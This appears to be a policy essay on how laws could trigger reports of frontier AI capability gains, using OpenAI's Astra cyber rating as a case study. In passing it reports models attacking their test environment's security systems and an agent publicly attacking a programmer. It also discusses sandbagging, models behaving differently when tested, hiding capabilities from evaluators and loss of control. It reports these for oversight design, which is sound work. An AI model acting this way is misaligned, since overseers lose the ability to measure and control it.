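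Suppose a company's new in-house model triples the speed of its research and is also much better at hacking. The hacking ability belongs in the next summary if the company thinks it could lead to a large enough attack. The research speed belongs there only if the company connects it to a listed catastrophe, for example by concluding that staff could lose control of models that improve so quickly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on dangerous capabilities, makes roughly that connection, so OpenAI might well mention research speed. A company that saw faster research as purely a commercial success could probably leave it out lawfully. Even a summary that mentioned the speedup would not have to give its size, the model's name, the model's test scores or the date staff noticed it.

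The other regular source is the transparency report that a developer must publish when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. But the New York State Senate's text distinguishes deploying a model from using it "extensively internally" and requires a public report only for deployment, so a company can use a model in-house indefinitely without publishing one.

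### Four possible triggers

The table compares four designs for a capability trigger. The wording and numbers are illustrations, not anyone's formal proposal.

| Trigger | Possible wording: report when... | Who measures | How a company could game it | Likely false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own threshold | you cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold in your published framework | The company's safety staff | Set the threshold high, or raise it as a model gets close | A cautious finding that later tests reverse |
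| AI R&D multiplier | AI makes your research more than three times as fast | The company's research managers | Assume that people would have done the work quickly anyway | A burst of progress that came from more computing power |
| Jump on set tests | an unreleased model beats your best released one by 15 points on a test the state has chosen | The company or an outside laboratory | Test a weakened version, or put off testing | Chance, or a model that met the answers in training |
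| Large internal deployment | an unreleased model takes up more than 5% of your research computing | The company's computing records | Divide the work among several versions of the model | Routine upgrades that bring little new ability |

### The company's own threshold: OpenAI's Astra

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in August 2026 shows how the first design might work. The company's framework sets High and Critical thresholds in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A group of senior staff recommends what safeguards a model needs, and the company's leadership can reject its advice.

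A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

After a few days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused any work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. A White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

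OpenAI had not yet decided that Astra was over the threshold, although Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote later that month that the model had "hit" it. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* still described the company's evidence as preliminary. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Astra was the first model that OpenAI had rated Critical for cybersecurity (Fried, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, 2026). The company had released it by 4 September, according to Fadilpašić's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (2026).

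The next table applies several rules to those dates. It assumes that the three-monthly summaries fall due at the end of each calendar quarter.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours after the company cannot rule out the threshold | The conclusion of 6 August | 9 August |
| 72 hours after the company decides the model has reached it | The decision OpenAI announced on 1 September | 4 September |
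| Public report at release | The release | 4 September |
| Three-monthly summary | The calendar | 30 September |
| Critical safety incident report | Nothing, since no incident occurred | None due |

A trigger that required a firm finding would have produced a report at about the time of release, when the public report was due anyway. The looser wording would have produced one almost four weeks earlier. It would also cause more false alarms, but a company that has seriously considered the question and can't answer no already has information officials would want.

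OpenAI made its announcement 17 days after admitting that its models had attacked Hugging Face, when it had a strong incentive to look careful. Another company might disclose less when it is under less scrutiny. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was also revising its framework by 18 August. OpenAI may have had good reasons to revise it, but being able to change its own thresholds also lets a company decide when it has to report.

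New York's law gives a large developer 30 days to publish and justify a material change to its framework. A developer could raise a threshold on 1 March, finish a model on 10 March that would have crossed the old threshold, and publish the change on 31 March. Legislators could prevent this by applying the threshold that was in force when the developer began training the model.

The April 2025 framework also required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified good enough safeguards. This precaution is sensible, but it gives staff a reason to hope that a model isn't Critical.

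Astra's behaviour in tests supports the forecasters' point that ability can grow without incidents. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, while Astra, which is much better at hacking, never tried. The tests were simulated, and a model might have held back because it recognised that it was being tested. Still, an office that relied on incident reports could have received more of them about the weaker model than about the stronger one.

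The August and September statements also omitted Astra's rating for AI self-improvement, which the framework tracks and which short-timeline forecasters most want to know. The August statement did mention significant advances in "agentic coding", or programming that a model does largely by itself. If a reporting trigger covered every area in a company's framework, the company would at least have to file a report when it couldn't rule out that a model had reached the self-improvement threshold.

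### A measured research speed-up

OpenAI's definition of Critical self-improvement comes close to setting a multiplier for the speed of AI progress. A model qualifies if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it brings about a new generation of models in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. The framework gives four weeks per generation as an example.

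OpenAI calls the second test a lagging indicator. If "several months" means three, the company would have developed about three generations of models before it met the test, and made as much progress as 15 months would have brought at the 2024 rate. A state that used this wording in a law would get its report after the events it wanted reported.

The framework's fivefold figure also differs from an AI R&D multiplier of 5 because it includes gains from extra computing power. AI 2027 assumes that better algorithms normally account for half of progress. On that assumption, a multiplier of m speeds up overall progress by a factor of (m + 1)/2, so a fivefold speed-up needs a multiplier of 9. A company with a multiplier of 6 would progress only 3.5 times as fast overall, below OpenAI's threshold.

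A law could set a lower threshold and drop the waiting period, but somebody would still have to measure the multiplier, and nobody observes how long research would have taken without AI. Suppose a team finishes a project in 10 weeks. If one manager thinks it would have taken 20 weeks without AI and another thinks 40, their estimates give multipliers of 2 and 4. With a threshold of 3, whether the company had to report would depend on which manager it asked.

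A company could narrow the range by picking some projects at random and having people do them without AI. This comparison would be expensive, however, because staff would have to do real work more slowly. It would also become less natural as staff forgot how to work without AI or stopped attempting projects that were feasible only with it. A requirement to regularly report the estimate and its method seems more workable than a penalty that depends on whether the true figure was 2.9 or 3.1.

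### A jump on set tests

Test scores are easier to check, at least while the tests remain difficult. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. After a perfect score, the test can't measure further gains. OpenAI also worried that the material might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently.

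Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new version and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. But a law could not easily have specified that test in advance, because the flaws it contained became public only between June and August. The test was also small. On a test of 20 questions, each extra correct answer adds five points, so three lucky answers would set off a 15-point trigger.

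More tests produce more false alarms. Suppose five companies each run ten tests a month on a new version of a model, and one result in 50 shows a jump by chance. The state would receive 12 false alarms a year from 600 results. It could handle those by asking for a second test, but it would have more trouble with a company that withheld the computing power a model needed to do well, or with a model that deliberately did badly. OpenAI's framework addresses deliberate underperformance by models, known as sandbagging, and proposes using a cautious upper estimate of the model's real ability.

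In addition to ExploitBench, OpenAI relied on experts who tested Astra against a hardened browser and operating system. Astra built an attack that ran commands on a computer when the browser opened a single file. It also combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control of the machine. This is probably better evidence than any score, but it depends on experts choosing a difficult target and recognising success. It is easier for a law to require a company to bring in such experts than to specify what they must find.

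### Large internal deployment

Under the fourth trigger, a company would report that it had started using an unreleased model on a large scale, and officials could then ask why. This trigger would not measure ability, but a major gain should usually set it off, because companies have a strong reason to move their research onto a much better model quickly.

Computing records would settle most disputes, and the state could require companies to keep them so that an auditor could check them months later. New York's law already requires a large developer to explain how it reviews risk before using a model "extensively internally", and OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards before large-scale internal use of a model rated High for cybersecurity. Neither sets a numerical threshold for such use. A state could set one and count use of all versions of a model together, so that a company couldn't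 stay below it by splitting use among them.

If five companies each moved to a new internal model every two months, the state would get 30 notices a year. Most would be of little interest, and many would cover minor upgrades, but an office with a few knowledgeable staff could handle that number. A worse problem is that a small team might make an important discovery with a model that nobody else in the company is using. The trigger would miss it until the company expanded the model's use. It might also miss a model that was dangerous to run even briefly, so the law would need a rule on thresholds as well as one on internal deployment.

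### What the stress tests of reporting criteria found

Gomez and colleagues tested how criteria that can apply before harm occurs might work in practice. They drew up 27 possible considerations from AI law and fields such as public health and finance, then reduced them to eight criteria. An assessor applies the criteria in order to decide whether an event needs international coordination ("escalate"), some help or information sharing ("alert"), or no international response ("discard").

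Even if no one has been hurt, the third criterion requires immediate escalation if a model has helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, its weights have been stolen, or its developer has lost control of it. This copies a World Health Organization rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues would treat other events the same way if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and the resulting harm.

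They applied the criteria to ten cases and then varied the facts to see what would change the result.

| Result | Cases |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | Espionage by a Chinese-linked group using Anthropic's Claude Code; mass production of sexualised deepfakes; psychological harm to chatbot users; an influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence; a Russian-linked network planting propaganda in AI training data |
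| Alert (2) | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; an AI agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code |
| Discard (3) | An alleged plot to use ricin, a poison; Israel's reported use of AI to identify military targets; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events but less well for harm that builds up slowly. The deepfakes qualified for escalation only because one criterion lets an assessor count related events together. At the peak, users were making about 6,700 images an hour, and each image scored as only moderately serious.

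The tests provide less support for triggers that do not require harm. None of the ten cases was a theft of model weights. The ricin plot was the only weapons case, and the assessors discarded it because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. The case they chose to represent loss of control produced an alert instead of an immediate escalation. The assessors used their own judgement throughout, and the study acknowledges that others might have reached different results.

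No case was a pure gain in capability either, and the method could not easily have handled one. The first criterion is whether AI helped cause the incident, so if a model simply became very good at research, there would be no incident to assess. Gomez and colleagues considered using a system's autonomy or an event's novelty as separate criteria, but decided that neither was sufficient by itself.

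Gomez and colleagues' most useful idea for capability reporting is their approach to slow harms. Banks expect some fraud every day, so they track their losses and raise an alarm when these exceed a set tolerance. Gomez and colleagues want AI companies to watch for unusual changes in psychological harm in the same way. This approach could also suit a gradual rise in research speed, which has no obvious starting moment either. Companies could report the same few measures every three months, and officials could ask questions when the trend steepened. This needs agreed definitions and several reports before anyone knows what is normal, which is a good reason to start collecting reports while the multiplier is low.

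### Plans to limit self-improving AI

California officials have proposed measures that go well beyond reporting. Their November 2026 report recommends letting the state cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, which the governor describes as AI designing its own successor without human input. It also calls for transparency into how far companies have automated AI research. Under its proposals, the state would set baseline safety standards itself, and companies would undergo independent testing during training and development as well as at release.

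Independent testing could solve part of the measurement problem, because the company would no longer be the only judge of its own model. In September Newsom ordered agencies to speed up work on two new laws that could help provide independent testers. SB 813 creates a framework for organisations that verify AI safety, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors.

A cap would need a measure of what it limits. "Without human input" would be a poor measure, because a company could keep an engineer to approve each design and claim that a human was involved. Research could also become several times faster while people still chose the projects. Like the proposed shutdown power, a cap would depend on officials learning about the model in time.

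Ziosi and co-authors treat self-improvement as a problem that SB 53 does not yet solve. They describe the law's approach as trusting companies to manage their risks and disclose the evidence, while the government verifies the companies' claims. They argue that California will need to strengthen its ability to evaluate models and to respond to the challenges that would arise if AI fully automated AI research. Verification requires skilled people, whom the companies also want to hire. One author has since joined Cal OES, another has joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers now works at OpenAI.

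At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The proposal has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and government powers to pace frontier development. One speed limit would be a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Amodei thinks stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable.

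The waiting period depends on someone deciding that a model is "much stronger", and a company that faces a 90-day delay will have a strong incentive to find that it is only somewhat stronger. This is why embedded evaluators are the best part of the plan. They would have access like that of employees, so they could notice a capability gain when the staff did, without waiting for a report. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. A law would need to protect them from dismissal for unwelcome findings and specify when they must inform the government.

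Amodei's proposed rules would bind his company, Anthropic, but they might also protect its position as one of the leaders. The proposals have met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*). Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and may pass an AI bill, though the White House could well resist it (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). California may move sooner, since Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly on legislation after he takes office in January (Newsroom America, 2026, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*).

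### Are these definitions too weak for a law?

There is a serious argument against putting any capability trigger in a statute. Capabilities grow gradually, so any line will be somewhat arbitrary. Companies write their own thresholds, and tests can become useless within months. Measuring the most important quantity, research speed, requires guessing what people would have done without AI. Companies could spend heavily on lawyers and tests without giving officials a clear picture. Gomez and colleagues criticise existing laws for thresholds that nobody can test in practice, and a badly drafted capability trigger would add another. A company can also reasonably object to a $1 million penalty for misjudging something that specialists can't define.

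Much of this argument applies to the present laws too. A developer must already decide whether a model's deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", which is at least as vague as deciding whether it can rule out that a model has crossed a threshold the developer set itself. The law also works with imperfect thresholds elsewhere. For example, the threshold of 10^26 operations for a frontier model is arbitrary, but a company can tell whether a model exceeds it.

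A definition also does not have to be very accurate if meeting it only requires a company to send a notice. Astra's first rating was uncertain for more than three weeks, but the early announcement was still useful because people learned what OpenAI knew and what it did not. Making Astra safer took more resources. Constantin estimates that OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% more computing, whereas a notice might take a few staff a day or two. Stronger measures, such as a shutdown or a 90-day wait, should require better evidence than a notice does.

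The reply is most convincing for cybersecurity, where experts can test whether a model can break into a real target. It is weaker for AI research, where a workable rule would probably require a company to give notice when it starts using a new model widely and to report a standard set of facts every three months. These could include the company's ratings under its own framework, its best internal and public test scores, the share of research computing that unreleased models use, and its estimate of the multiplier with the reasoning behind it. None of these is decisive, but a company would find it harder to make all of them look normal during a fast gain. Both laws also already prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

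Such a rule would still fail if a company did not test its models properly or a model hid what it could do. Independent testers and embedded evaluators would reduce the risk of poor testing. They would help less with hidden capabilities, since a model that could fool its developer might fool them as well.

New York's office may be able to try requiring reports of capability gains under its power to consider additional reporting requirements, but California would need a new law. In the meantime, from January, a New York official could ask a large developer's named contact how much AI is speeding up the company's research, although the company might decline to answer.
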